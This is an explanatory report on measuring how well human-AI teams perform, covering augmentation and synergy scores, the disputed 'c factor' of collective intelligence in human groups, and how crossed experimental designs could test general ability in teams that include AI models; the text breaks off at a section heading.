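# Measuring the collective intelligence of human-AI teams

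## What is measured when a person and an AI work together?

Research on human-AI teams studies how well people and AI systems perform when they work together on a task. A team may be a radiologist who reads scans with a program that marks suspicious areas, or a student who drafts an essay with a chatbot. Psychologists have long measured how human groups perform, and some have looked for a general ability in groups that resembles intelligence in a single person. Computer scientists brought tests built for machines working alone. Measuring human-AI teams requires methods from both fields, which use somewhat different terms.

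Measuring human-AI teams matters for two practical reasons. Most people who use an AI model work with it as a partner, so their results depend only partly on the model's own ability. Many safety arrangements also depend on a person checking the model's work, and that person and the model are a team even if no one has tested them as one.

### What a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score an AI model working alone. The tasks are usually questions with known answers, and the score is the percentage that the model gets right. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, consists of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Leading models answer more than 90% of them correctly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI.

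Benchmarks are popular because a developer can run one repeatedly while building a model, at little cost, and anyone can compare two models tested on the same one. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but adds that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. But according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), most researchers report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself, so they credit a model that scores well on a set of mathematics problems with mathematical reasoning.

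That inference can go wrong even for the model by itself, for instance when its training data contained the test questions. Inferring what a person can do with the model takes a further step, and *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* shows how large that step can be. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three language models. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

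When the experimenters gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the control group. A lack of medical knowledge in the models can't explain much of this gap. Some people left out important symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of the conversations. The rest of the loss came from people who left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are several generations old, and newer ones may be better at asking for what the user has left out.

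### Three scores and two differences

To find out what a team adds, an experimenter needs three numbers from the same tasks. The human-alone score, *H*, is the performance of people without AI. The AI-alone score, *A*, is the performance of the model without people. (It differs from a benchmark score only in that the tasks are the experiment's own.) The team score, *T*, is what the two achieve together. Two differences then do most of the work:

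- Augmentation = *T* − *H*
- Synergy = *T* − max(*H*, *A*)

Augmentation is the team's gain over the person working alone. Synergy is its gain over whichever of the two does better alone, judged by average score across all the tasks. Both terms follow Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), whose *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments. They define each term as a condition that a team either meets or fails; writing it as a difference also gives the size of the gain or loss. They reserve "negative synergy" for a team that scores below both of its members, whereas a negative figure in the formula above means only that the team scored below the better one.

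One experiment in the collection asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Augmentation is 69 − 55 = +14 percentage points, and synergy is 69 − 73 = −4 points. A travel site deciding whether to give its human moderators the AI would count this team as a success, but a site that could let the AI sort reviews alone would count it as a failure, because adding people lowered accuracy.

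The figures come originally from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), which confirms the pattern but also complicates it. The experimenters scripted the AI's answers instead of using a working model. Every participant saw the AI judge 22 of 30 reviews correctly (73%) but was told that it was 90% accurate. The experimenters recruited 25 people online for each condition and later excluded a few.

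They also tested two versions of the team, one in which people saw only the AI's answer and one in which they also saw a warning about the kinds of review the AI handled badly, such as those under 50 words. Only the team with warnings beat unaided people by a statistically significant margin, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 22 points. The midpoint of that interval is 14 points, which is the gap between 55% and 69%, so the 69% appears to belong to people who had the warnings as well as the answers. (The paper's text gives the unaided score as 56%, but the difference is unimportant here.) Neither version of the team reached the AI's 73%, though the study had too few participants to measure the shortfall precisely.

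A team could score 69% with no skill at telling good advice from bad. If people took the AI's answer on a random 78% of the reviews and kept their own on the rest, they would score 0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55 = 69. A team that always chose the right answer when either the person or the AI had it would score about 88% (1 − 0.45 × 0.27), assuming their mistakes were unrelated. The room for synergy is therefore between the AI's 73% and this 88%.

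It sometimes does. Cabrera and colleagues used the same design, with the AI again fixed at 73%, for photographs of birds, and there the team beat both of its members. These are the scores for the two tasks as Vaccaro and colleagues give them:

| Task | Human-alone | AI-alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

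The hotel team has higher augmentation, but the bird team has higher synergy. When the person is the stronger partner, as with the birds, the two measures are equal. When the AI is stronger, synergy equals augmentation minus the AI's lead over the person (for the hotel reviews, 14 − 18 = −4). A better model can therefore help people more than its predecessor did and still produce lower synergy, if its own score rises more than the team's.

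The appropriate comparison depends on the choice someone faces. Vaccaro and colleagues consider augmentation useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They point out that where full automation is an option, most people who praise human-AI combinations assume that the combination beats either partner, since otherwise one would just use the better of the two. They also warn against relying on average accuracy where a rare error can be extremely harmful, as in radiology or bail decisions. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy but catches the worst mistakes may be well worth keeping, and neither difference would show this if the experimenter counted all errors equally.

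Many experiments cannot measure synergy because the experimenters never tested the AI alone. A newer, largely automated meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI-alone scores for only 171 of its 1,955 measured effects. Both meta-analyses found positive augmentation and a shortfall in synergy on average, but the effects varied widely.

### Three meanings of "collective intelligence"

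Researchers use the phrase "collective intelligence" for at least three different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Collective intelligence can mean a group's general ability across many kinds of task. The idea comes from intelligence testing, where people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor summarises this tendency. In *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, Woolley describes the equivalent procedure for groups. Researchers give each group a varied set of tasks, such as brainstorming, solving a sudoku and typing a text together against the clock, and check whether the same groups do well throughout. The resulting factor is called the c factor, and researchers dispute whether it exists.

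Another meaning is a gain over the group's own members on a particular task. Janssens, Meslec and Leenders (2022), in *Collective intelligence in teams*, divide this into weak synergy, where the team beats its average member, and strong synergy, where it beats its best one. "Synergy" here means the strong kind. The hotel-review team had only weak synergy, since its 69% was above the 64% average of its members' scores (55% and 73%) but below the higher score.

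A group can easily have high general ability and low synergy, or the reverse. A c factor measures a group's general ability relative to other groups, while synergy is measured relative to the people or machines in the group. A committee of brilliant people might outperform every other committee on every task and still do worse each time than its best member would have done alone.

The remaining meaning of collective intelligence is the averaging of many independent judgments, often called the wisdom of crowds. If a hundred people guess the number of sweets in a jar, some guess too high and others too low. If the errors are independent and don't lean in one direction, they largely cancel when the guesses are averaged. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses, so the average of a hundred guesses has about a tenth of the error of a single guess. The people guessing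 don't need to talk to each other. Janssens and colleagues leave the wisdom of crowds out of their review of teams, although the boundary is not sharp, since they count the pooling of several radiologists' separate readings as research on synergy. This report covers only general ability and synergy.

### What makes a score worth having

A team score is a kind of test result, and psychologists have standard ways of asking whether a test result is any good.

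A measurement is reliable to the degree that repeating it gives the same result. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) applies this standard to benchmarks: a second run should, in theory, give the same result as the first. This is harder to achieve with teams because people learn. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw the warnings became about 0.6 points more accurate with each review. At that rate, they would have scored about 12 points higher on a test made of the last ten reviews than on one made of the first ten.

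A reliable test may still be useless for its intended purpose. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a separately measured outcome. A driving test has predictive validity if people who do well on it later have fewer accidents. For a team score, the outcome might be the quality of the team's work a month later on tasks that were not in the test.

Incremental validity, a stricter standard, is how much a score improves a forecast beyond what other available scores already provide. For example, a letter from a tenant's previous landlord has incremental validity only if the new landlord predicts late rent better with the letter and a credit report than with the credit report alone. Similarly, if benchmark scores account for 30% of the variation in how well people do their jobs with different models, and benchmark and team scores together account for 38%, the team scores add 8 percentage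 points.

This matters for team tests because they are expensive. Researchers have to recruit people, pay them and keep the conditions equal, while a benchmark needs only a computer. A team score might forecast results well and still add nothing to what cheaper tests of the person and the model already show, because able people and strong models both tend to raise it. To justify its cost, a team test has to measure something about the combination that the separate tests do not.

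The following sections address whether team scores predict outcomes better than model benchmarks do, and what we can learn from those scores about human oversight, meaning any arrangement in which a person can review, correct or stop what an AI system does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats human checking of AI output as still necessary in fields such as medicine and finance, but also warns that people trust wrong answers that sound fluent and confident.

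A good team score does not guarantee that people are checking the AI's answers well. In the hotel-review experiment, people read warnings that the AI was right on only 40% of one kind of review and 20% of another, so reversing its answers would have been right more often than following them. Cabrera and colleagues found that these people did not do significantly better on those reviews than people working without the AI. The team's gain came from the other reviews, where the AI was nearly always right and people followed it more often.

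## Do groups of people have a general intelligence of their own?

The general factor in individual test scores, which psychologists call *g*, is the main thing that IQ tests measure. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern behind it, which is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Skill with words could instead have been unrelated to skill at puzzles, or practice at one could have made people worse at the other. About a century later, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups.

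"Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups" reported that groups, like individuals, have a general factor of intelligence, which it called *c*. It also claimed that *c* is a property of the group, so it can't be worked out from the members' IQs. Most of the later dispute is about this second claim.

### Forty groups and five tasks

In Study 1, Woolley and colleagues randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, which worked together for up to five hours. Each member first took an intelligence test alone. Then each group brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made a joint judgment on a moral problem, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. The experimenters took these tasks from an established classification of group work, which distinguishes generating ideas, choosing answers, negotiating and carrying out a plan. At the end of the session,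 each group played checkers against a computer. The experimenters left the checkers score out of the test battery so they could use the game as a criterion task, a separate task for checking whether the battery predicts performance outside it.

Factor analysis is the standard way to look for a general ability in such scores. Researchers first rescale each task's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a count of typed words doesn't outweigh a count of solved puzzles. They then correlate every task with every other. A correlation (*r*) of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in strict proportion, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one score that the other accounts for. In Study 1, the ten correlations among the five tasks were all positive but mostly modest. They averaged .28 and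 ranged from .12, between brainstorming and moral reasoning, to .50, between the visual puzzles and typing.

A computer then finds the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from group to group. The squared weights must add up to 1, since larger weights would otherwise always increase the variance. The sum varies widely if the same groups tend to do well on every task, because otherwise high and low scores cancel. This sum is the first factor, and its variance is the first eigenvalue. Five tasks with a variance of 1 each have a total variance of 5, so the first eigenvalue divided by 5 is the share of the variance that the first factor explains. Repeating the search on the remaining variation yields a second factor, a third and so on. One large factor followed by several small ones is the usual sign of a general ability, and a group's weighted total on the large factor is its *c*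 score.

In Study 1, the first factor explained 43% of the variance and the second explained 18%. In Study 2, with 152 groups of two to five people, the figures were 44% and 20%. The first factor in IQ tests typically explains 30–50% of the variance, and Woolley and colleagues concluded that they had found its equivalent in groups.

### How impressive is 43%?

When every pair of tasks has the same correlation *r*, the first eigenvalue of a battery of *k* tasks is simply 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. For five tasks:

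- with an average correlation of .28, the eigenvalue is about 1 + 4(.28) = 2.12, and 2.12 / 5 = 42%
- with no correlation at all, it is 1 + 4(0) = 1, and 1 / 5 = 20%

(The real correlations in Study 1 were unequal, which raises 42% to the reported 43%.)

So 43% should be compared with 20%, not zero. Rearranged, the same formula gives the first factor's share as *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*, which for Study 1 is 28% plus 14%. The 28% reflects how strongly the tasks correlate. The 14% arises only because the battery is short, and it would shrink to 7% with ten tasks. A five-task battery reaches the bottom of the 30–50% range with an average correlation of just .125, which means that one task accounts for less than 2% of the variance in another.

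Chance also inflates the first factor, because even unrelated tasks will correlate a little in a sample of 40 groups. Woolley and colleagues checked for this with parallel analysis, which uses random data to estimate how large an eigenvalue chance can produce. Their cutoff was an eigenvalue of 1.38, or 28% of the variance of five tasks, and the first factor was well above it in both studies. In a stricter factor analysis that counts only the variance the tasks share, the first factor explained 31% in Study 1 and 35% in Study 2.

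The 43% is therefore mostly another way of stating an average correlation of .28. The pattern is real but moderate, and it is not obviously weaker than in individuals, at least on short tests. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found an average squared loading of 30% across eight sets of group data (a loading is the correlation between a task and the factor). A short IQ test that 85 people took individually also gave 30%.

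### What the first studies predicted

In Study 1, *c* correlated .52 with groups' checkers scores, though with only 40 groups, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about .25 and .72. Checkers scores correlated only .18 with members' average IQ and .13 with the highest IQ in the group, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Woolley and colleagues then put *c* and average IQ into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant. A rise of one standard deviation in *c* went with a rise of .51 standard deviations in the checkers score, compared with .08 for the same rise in average IQ.

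Study 2 used a harder criterion task, in which groups had half an hour to plan and build a house, garage and pool from limited materials under strict building codes. In predicting performance on this task, the standardized coefficient was .36 for *c* and .05 for average IQ. Across both studies, *c* correlated only weakly with members' intelligence (.15 with their average IQ and .19 with the highest).

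Among 63 people who did the building task alone, IQ correlated with performance at *r* = .33. Among groups, the correlation between average IQ and performance was .18. Averaging alone could produce much of this drop, so the drop doesn't show that working in a group makes individual intelligence less important. When people join groups at random, high and low IQs partly offset each other, so groups of three differ in average IQ only about 58% as much as individuals differ in IQ (1/√3). If each IQ point mattered exactly as much in groups, and everything else varied as before, a correlation of .33 would fall to about .20.

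### Social sensitivity, turn-taking and women

Woolley and colleagues also looked for group characteristics that might explain *c*. Social sensitivity predicted it (*r* = .26), but cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not. They measured social sensitivity with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is feeling or thinking. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower *c* scores (*r* = −.41 between *c* and the variance in speaking turns). Only some of the groups wore the badges that recorded speech, so this result doesn't cover the full sample. Groups with a larger share of women scored higher (*r* = .23), largely because the women did better than the men on the eyes test. In a regression that included all three characteristics, each had similar predictive power, but only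 social sensitivity was statistically significant.

These are correlations. Nobody made a group share its speaking turns more evenly and then retested it, so even turn-taking may be as much a result of working well together as a cause of it.

In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014) assigned 68 groups of four either to sit around a table or to communicate only by text chat without knowing who their partners were. Members' average scores on the eyes test correlated .53 with *c* in the face-to-face groups and .55 in the chat groups, whose members never saw one another's eyes. Engel and colleagues infer that the test measures a broader ability to reason about other people's minds. It may also partly measure general intelligence. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) found that average eyes-test scores correlated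 .35 with average IQ across 29 student groups, though with so few groups this could be chance.

Rowe and colleagues found no significant link between group test scores and any of the three characteristics. Their result for social sensitivity hardly conflicts with the original one, since their correlation of .27 was almost the same as the original .26, and 29 groups are too few to distinguish a correlation of that size from zero. The other two results were more discouraging because the correlations were in the opposite direction from the original ones. Groups with more uneven turn-taking scored slightly higher (.19), and groups with a larger share of women scored slightly lower (−.17).

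*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) is the largest analysis of what predicts *c*, combining 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. How the group worked together predicted *c* best, followed by members' individual skill and then the group's composition. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that the measures of collaboration were about twice as important as individual skill. The share of women again predicted performance, through social perceptiveness. Individual skill mattered more in this analysis than it seemed to in 2010.

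### One factor or several?

Riedl and colleagues also tested whether the factor appears at this scale. The average correlation between tasks was .27 and the first factor explained 44% of the variance, almost the same as in 2010. But all 22 studies came from the team's own research programme and used its online test battery, and only about half had been published, as Rowe and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper. The analysis is therefore good evidence that the result recurs with that battery, but not that other researchers would get it with other tasks.

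Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, had already reanalysed six earlier samples and concluded that the general factor explained little of the variance on many of the tasks. The correlations from Study 1 illustrate the objection:

| Task in Study 1 | Correlation with *c* | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | .86 | 74% |
| Typing | .80 | 64% |
| Shopping trip | .66 | 44% |
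| Moral reasoning | .42 | 18% |
| Brainstorming | .38 | 14% |

The last column averages 43%, but only the shopping trip is close to that. A manager would learn little from *c* about which team would brainstorm well, even though brainstorming was part of the test.

Credé and Howardson also suspected that some groups had not tried. In one task, teams had ten minutes to list uses for a brick and got a point for each, however impractical, and at least one team scored zero. Credé found it hard to believe that a team could not think of a single use, according to the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017). A group that gives up on everything scores badly on everything, which makes unrelated tasks look related. If 39 groups have uncorrelated scores on two tasks and a fortieth scores three standard deviations below average on both, that one group creates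 a correlation of about .18. If it did equally badly on five tasks, the first factor would explain roughly a third of the variance, which is within the range typical of IQ tests.

The lowest brainstorming score in Study 1 was 9, so the team that listed no uses for a brick must have been in another sample. But one group did score three standard deviations below average on the visual puzzles. In Study 2, which had 152 groups, one such group would create a correlation of only about .06, so it would take several to produce the pattern.

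Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that Crede and Howardson had misread the evidence on how strongly the factor relates to the tasks, and that the data did not support effort or members' abilities as the source of the correlations. They agreed that the measures needed improvement. The 2010 finding that motivation did not predict *c* is also some evidence against low effort as the main explanation. The same correlations have since appeared in a much larger set of groups, so idle teams are unlikely to explain them unless such teams were common throughout.

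A more direct challenge came from an experiment that did not find these correlations. *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (Barlow and Dennis, LSE Business Review, 2017) describes a study of 86 groups of three to five people who worked over Gmail's chat program. The groups brainstormed, chose among alternatives, negotiated a shared plan, and worked on a more complex problem that required all three skills. When 91 people had done these tasks alone, their scores showed a general factor, which correlated .32 with a standard intelligence test. In the groups, the average correlation between tasks was −.05. Barlow and Dennis concluded that the group factor originally reported reflects an ability to work well face to face and does not carry over to text.

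Engel and colleagues had already published contrary evidence. In their text-only groups, the first factor explained 41% of the variance, compared with 49% in face-to-face groups, and in both cases the second factor explained less than half as much as the first. The two experiments used different tasks and software. Engel and colleagues used purpose-built software that took all the members through a longer series of tasks together, while Barlow and Dennis used an ordinary chat program and few tasks. Rowe and colleagues question the reliability of those few tasks. So communicating only by text doesn't rule out a general factor, but the factor doesn't appear with every set of tasks.

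The experiment by Barlow and Dennis also shows how misleading the percentage can be. The 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues reports that the first factor explained 42% of the variance in that experiment, almost the same as in Study 1. But the battery had only three tasks (the complex problem served as the criterion), so the baseline was 33% instead of 20%, and all three correlations among the tasks were negative. Such a factor separates groups that are good at one task from groups that are good at another, so it does not represent a general ability.

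Graf-Drasch and colleagues compared the published experiments and argued that a single factor holds for well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles and numerical reasoning, but not for ill-structured ones that involve creativity, planning or conflicting motives. This could explain the conflicting results. The table for Study 1 fits this explanation fairly well, since brainstorming and moral reasoning had the weakest relation to *c*. But planning the shopping trip, which was also an ill-structured task, had a fairly strong relation.

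Members of the original team have since moved towards a more complicated structure. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed a dataset with the same number of studies, people and groups as the 2021 analysis. The best model was a hierarchy with narrower abilities for memory, attention and reasoning. It did especially well for established groups, which had had time to learn how to work together. The hierarchy refines the original theory more than it abandons it, and psychologists often describe individual intelligence as a hierarchy too. The new model fits existing data better, but it still needs to be tested on new groups.

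In a 2024 paper, Rowe and colleagues tested 29 student groups and rejected a single factor in favor of two, one for solving new problems and one for accumulated knowledge. IQ researchers have used the same division for decades. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least .90, the two-factor model scored .83 and the single-factor model .69. Neither fit is good, and 29 groups are very few for choosing between such models. The average correlation between tasks is more informative. It was .26, close to the average that led Woolley and colleagues to propose a single factor, and by the formula above it gives a first factor that explains 41% of the variance.

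For someone choosing a team, the task may matter as much as any general ability. *The Task Space* (Hu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with individuals on a range of tasks. Depending on the task, teams ranged from three times worse than the strongest individual to 60% better, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals?*. This is evidence about synergy, or how teams compare with individuals, so it doesn't refute a *c* factor.

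### Is *c* only the members' IQ?

Even a clear general factor might simply reflect the intelligence of the individual members. The same people work on every task, so a group of clever people will tend to do well throughout. Bates and Gupta tested this in three studies with 106 groups in Britain and India. They found a general factor, but the members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group scores. They concluded that the link between the factor and individual IQ was "indistinguishable from 100%". In the original studies, the correlation was .15, which corresponds to about 2% of the differences.

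The choice of tasks probably explains part of this gap. Bates and Gupta drew heavily on established IQ tests, while Woolley and colleagues chose tasks from a classification that management researchers use. Results from the 29 student groups support this explanation, since the members' average IQ correlated .69 with the group's score on visual puzzles, a standard kind of IQ item, but only .24 with its score on the whole battery.

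Rowe and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison needs equivalent tests for individuals and groups, because otherwise a low correlation between *c* and IQ may only show that the tests measure different things. That is reasonable, but IQ items have a weakness as group tasks. If one member can solve a puzzle and explain the answer, the group needs little coordination, and its score will follow the members' IQs. A battery of such items could miss an ability that appears only when people have to divide work or settle a disagreement.

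Crede and Howardson made a related argument with simulations. Once they accounted for what members would score individually on the same tests, hardly any shared variance remained for *c* to explain. The simulations show only that this could have happened in the original groups, and Woolley, Kim and Malone disputed that members' abilities were responsible. The link between *c* and members' IQ also differs depending on who did the research. In the 2021 review, the average correlation was .10 in studies by Woolley and affiliated researchers and .32 in independent studies. Even a correlation of .32 would leave most of the variance in *c* unexplained, although part of that is measurement error.

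*c* might also be a property of the group without being much like intelligence. Rowe and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 138 studies by LePine and colleagues, who found that a general factor for teamwork quality correlated .27 with team performance. If *c* mainly reflects how well people coordinate, "teamwork" would be a plainer name for it. That interpretation would fit Riedl and colleagues' finding that collaboration predicts *c* best. It would also make *c* easier to change than IQ, since a group can adopt better working habits more easily than its members can become more intelligent.

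### Forecasts from group tests and from IQ

For practical purposes the name matters less than whether a group test forecasts results better than the members' IQ scores, which are cheaper to get. Rowe and colleagues pooled the evidence in 2021:

| Evidence | Outcome | Group test and outcome (*r*) | Members' IQ and outcome (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues, Study 1 | Checkers | .52 | .18 |
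| Woolley and colleagues, Study 2 | Building task | .28 | .18 |
| Rowe and colleagues, pooled studies of *c* | Various criterion tasks | .26 | .06 |
| Three older meta-analyses of IQ in groups | Various measures of group performance | – | .28 |
| Rowe and colleagues, 29 student groups | Ranking survival items | .11 | .20 |
| Rowe and colleagues, 30 students | Grades for group assignments | .47 | .40 |

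In the third row, *c* has a correlation of .26 with group performance, based on eight samples with 857 groups (95% confidence interval .10 to .40). The correlation for average IQ is .06, but it is based on only five samples with 366 groups, and its interval (−.08 to .20) includes zero. The older meta-analyses drew on more research, in laboratories and in workplaces, and found a correlation of .28 for IQ (.25 to .30). If that figure is used for IQ, *c* and average IQ predict group performance about equally well, and each accounts for 7% or 8% of the variance.

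Neither comparison is entirely fair. The older figure comes from different groups doing different work, so we can't conclude from it that IQ would have matched *c* on the tasks in the newer studies. But it is odd that IQ predicted almost nothing in the newer studies when it has predicted moderately well elsewhere. Short intelligence tests, unusual tasks or groups with similar average IQs could all have made IQ look like a weaker predictor than it is.

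The individual correlations behind the average of .26 also varied widely, from −.15 for changes in how *League of Legends* video-game teams learned from mistakes to .58 for learning in a coordination game. Timing may have raised some of the higher correlations. In Study 1, the groups played checkers at the end of the same session as the test battery, so a group that was bored or dominated by one member during the battery was likely to be so during checkers too. This would help *c* predict the checkers result without being evidence of a lasting ability.

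All but one of the samples behind the .26 came from Woolley and her colleagues. Of the 19 samples in the review, which covers research up to 2019, seven were independent. The original group and its affiliates reproduced the *c* factor in every attempt, while the independent attempts all failed wholly or partly, though in different ways. Barlow and Dennis found no general factor, while Bates and Gupta found a strong one but attributed it to IQ. Many of the studies were also too small to be decisive either way, since reliably detecting a correlation of .30 takes about 84 groups and only six of the 19 samples had that many.

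The exception among the samples was an early version of the data in the 2024 paper by Rowe and colleagues, so the pooled figure already includes the weak result on the survival task (.11). In that task, groups imagined that they had crashed on the moon and ranked 15 items by their value for survival. The paper's data on grades are new. Thirty of the students shared their marks for group assignments in their university courses. The group test predicted these marks slightly better than individual IQ did (.47 against .40), but the difference is far too small to matter with 30 people. The students presumably did much of that coursework with other teammates. If so, a correlation between their marks and the group test is more likely to reflect something about the individual student than about the group that took the test.

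The positive correlations between group tasks are well established. In the 2021 review, 163 of 171 were positive, and both supporters and critics have reported averages of .26 to .28, with Barlow and Dennis as the main exception. A total score can therefore serve as a rough index of how a group performs on tasks like those in the battery. But treating *c* as an intelligence separate from the members' own is not yet justified, because almost all the evidence that *c* improves predictions based on IQ comes from the team that proposed it. An independent experiment could settle much of this by giving equivalent tests to people alone and in groups, then using the scores to predict how well the groups perform on work they do weeks later. It would need about 115 groups to reliably detect a correlation of .26, nearly three times as many as Study 1 had.

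## Can a general group factor be measured in teams that include AI?

The evidence for a c factor in human groups is disputed but plentiful. Riedl and colleagues, for example, had scores from 1,356 groups. For teams that include an AI model, a brief search of the literature up to late 2026 found no study that gave a broad battery of tasks to many teams and tested for a general factor, though such a study may exist.

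Most experiments on human-AI teams use a single task. A review of research on mixed groups, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), concludes that the effects depend on the task and on how the members interact. In a word-guessing game, mixed groups beat all-human groups. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), however, all-human teams did better overall on a task that required close coordination, though not significantly better on the easy version. Neither experiment can show a c factor, because each used only one kind of task.

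### What a test would need

Suppose 100 teams complete the same five tasks, all using the same AI model. Because the model is equally capable in every team, differences in their scores come from the people, including how well they use that model, and from chance. Factor analysis uses only differences between teams, so a general factor in these scores would reflect differences between the people. That factor might be useful to an employer that had already chosen the model, but it wouldn't help the employer decide whether to switch to another.

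Giving different teams different models solves only part of the problem. *TRIBE* (2026) uses data from Minecraft search-and-rescue missions in which teams of three worked with one of six AI advisers, a human adviser or no adviser. In *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week experiment with 17 student teams, nine teams had an AI teammate designed to question their thinking and eight had a supportive one. With random assignment and enough teams, such designs can show which AI is associated with higher average scores, but not whether a particular team would have done as well with a different AI, because no team tried two. Pooling the teams without accounting for which AI each one had could even produce a spurious general factor, since a better model may raise a team's scores on every task.

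Separating these influences requires a crossed design, in which every team works with every model on every kind of task. The experiment in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) was partly crossed, because each leader solved six puzzles with human teammates and six with AI teammates. Half of the leaders started with the AI. The experimenters wrote two parallel sets of puzzles, since a leader who had already solved a puzzle would know the answer. But a leader is only one member of a team, and the experiment did not compare different AI models with each other.

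Here are invented scores for the smallest possible crossed design, with two teams, two models and two kinds of task:

| | Model X, writing | Model X, puzzles | Model Y, writing | Model Y, puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 74 | 54 | 72 | 60 | 65 |
| Team B | 56 | 40 | 62 | 62 | 55 |

The eight scores have an average of 60 and a variance of 100. Writing averages 66 and puzzles average 54, so each is 6 points from the overall average, and the kind of task accounts for 6² = 36% of the variance. An interaction is what the separate effects leave unexplained. Team A is 5 points above the overall average and Model X is 4 below it, so Team A should average 61 with Model X. It actually averages 64, and the extra 3 points correspond to 3² = 9% of the variance. The full breakdown is:

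| Source of variance | Share | Pattern in the invented scores |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 36% | Puzzles are harder than writing |
| Team | 25% | Team A does better on average |
| Model | 16% | Teams do better with Model Y |
| Team × model | 9% | Model Y helps Team B more than Team A |
| Model × task | 9% | Model Y helps more with puzzles |
| Team × task | 4% | Team A's lead is larger in writing |
| All three together | 1% | A small remainder, which would include chance |

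The four rows that involve the team add up to 39%, and they determine how far a team's ability carries over. If the same shares held across many teams, scores on two kinds of task would correlate at 25/39 = .64 when each team used a different model for each task. With one model for both tasks, the correlation would be (25 + 9)/39 = .87, because a team that happens to suit the model benefits both times. A study with a single model would therefore make team ability look more general than it is. (Real correlations would probably be much lower than either figure, since the average in human groups is about .27.)

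A real study would need many more teams, and it would need more than two or three models to draw conclusions about models in general. To test incremental validity, it would also need a criterion task and scores for the people and the models working alone.

Such a study would be expensive but possible. If each group did five ten-minute tasks with each of three models, it would work for 150 minutes, half as long as some groups in the first c-factor study. Writing three equivalent versions of every task would be harder.

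### Easy tasks and changing models

Many tasks that test human groups well, such as typing a text against the clock or listing uses for a brick, would be useless for testing a team that includes a capable model. A model can list hundreds of uses in a minute, so a team's score on the brick task would mostly measure how long the team let the model run.

Puzzles with right answers have a different problem when the model can solve them by itself. If it can solve all 20 in a battery, a team that copies its answers scores 20, and a team that wrongly overrules it twice scores 18. Any general factor in such scores would reflect people's willingness to accept the model's answers, and it might predict *worse* performance on tasks where the model is often wrong.

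An item is useful only if the model sometimes gets it wrong and people can help with it. Choosing items because one model fails them makes the battery specific to that model, and the next model may solve them all. Open-ended tasks such as writing or planning have no obvious maximum score, but someone has to judge the results, and judges disagree.

A new version of the model makes the test harder to validate even if the battery remains difficult. If a team takes the test in March and the criterion task in June, and the developer updates the model in between, the team has in effect replaced a member. A weak correlation between the two results might then mean that the test was poor, or just that the team had changed.

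Researchers can reduce this problem by using a fixed version of the model and recording its settings. But developers eventually withdraw old versions, and then nobody can reassemble the teams that were tested. Researchers can instead treat each version as another model in a crossed design and measure how much the teams' ranking changes between versions. In the invented table, Team A leads by 16 points with Model X but by only 4 with Model Y. If Y were an update of X, a test taken before the update would correctly predict that Team A would still lead afterward, but it would greatly overstate the margin.

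### Mixed groups in a word game

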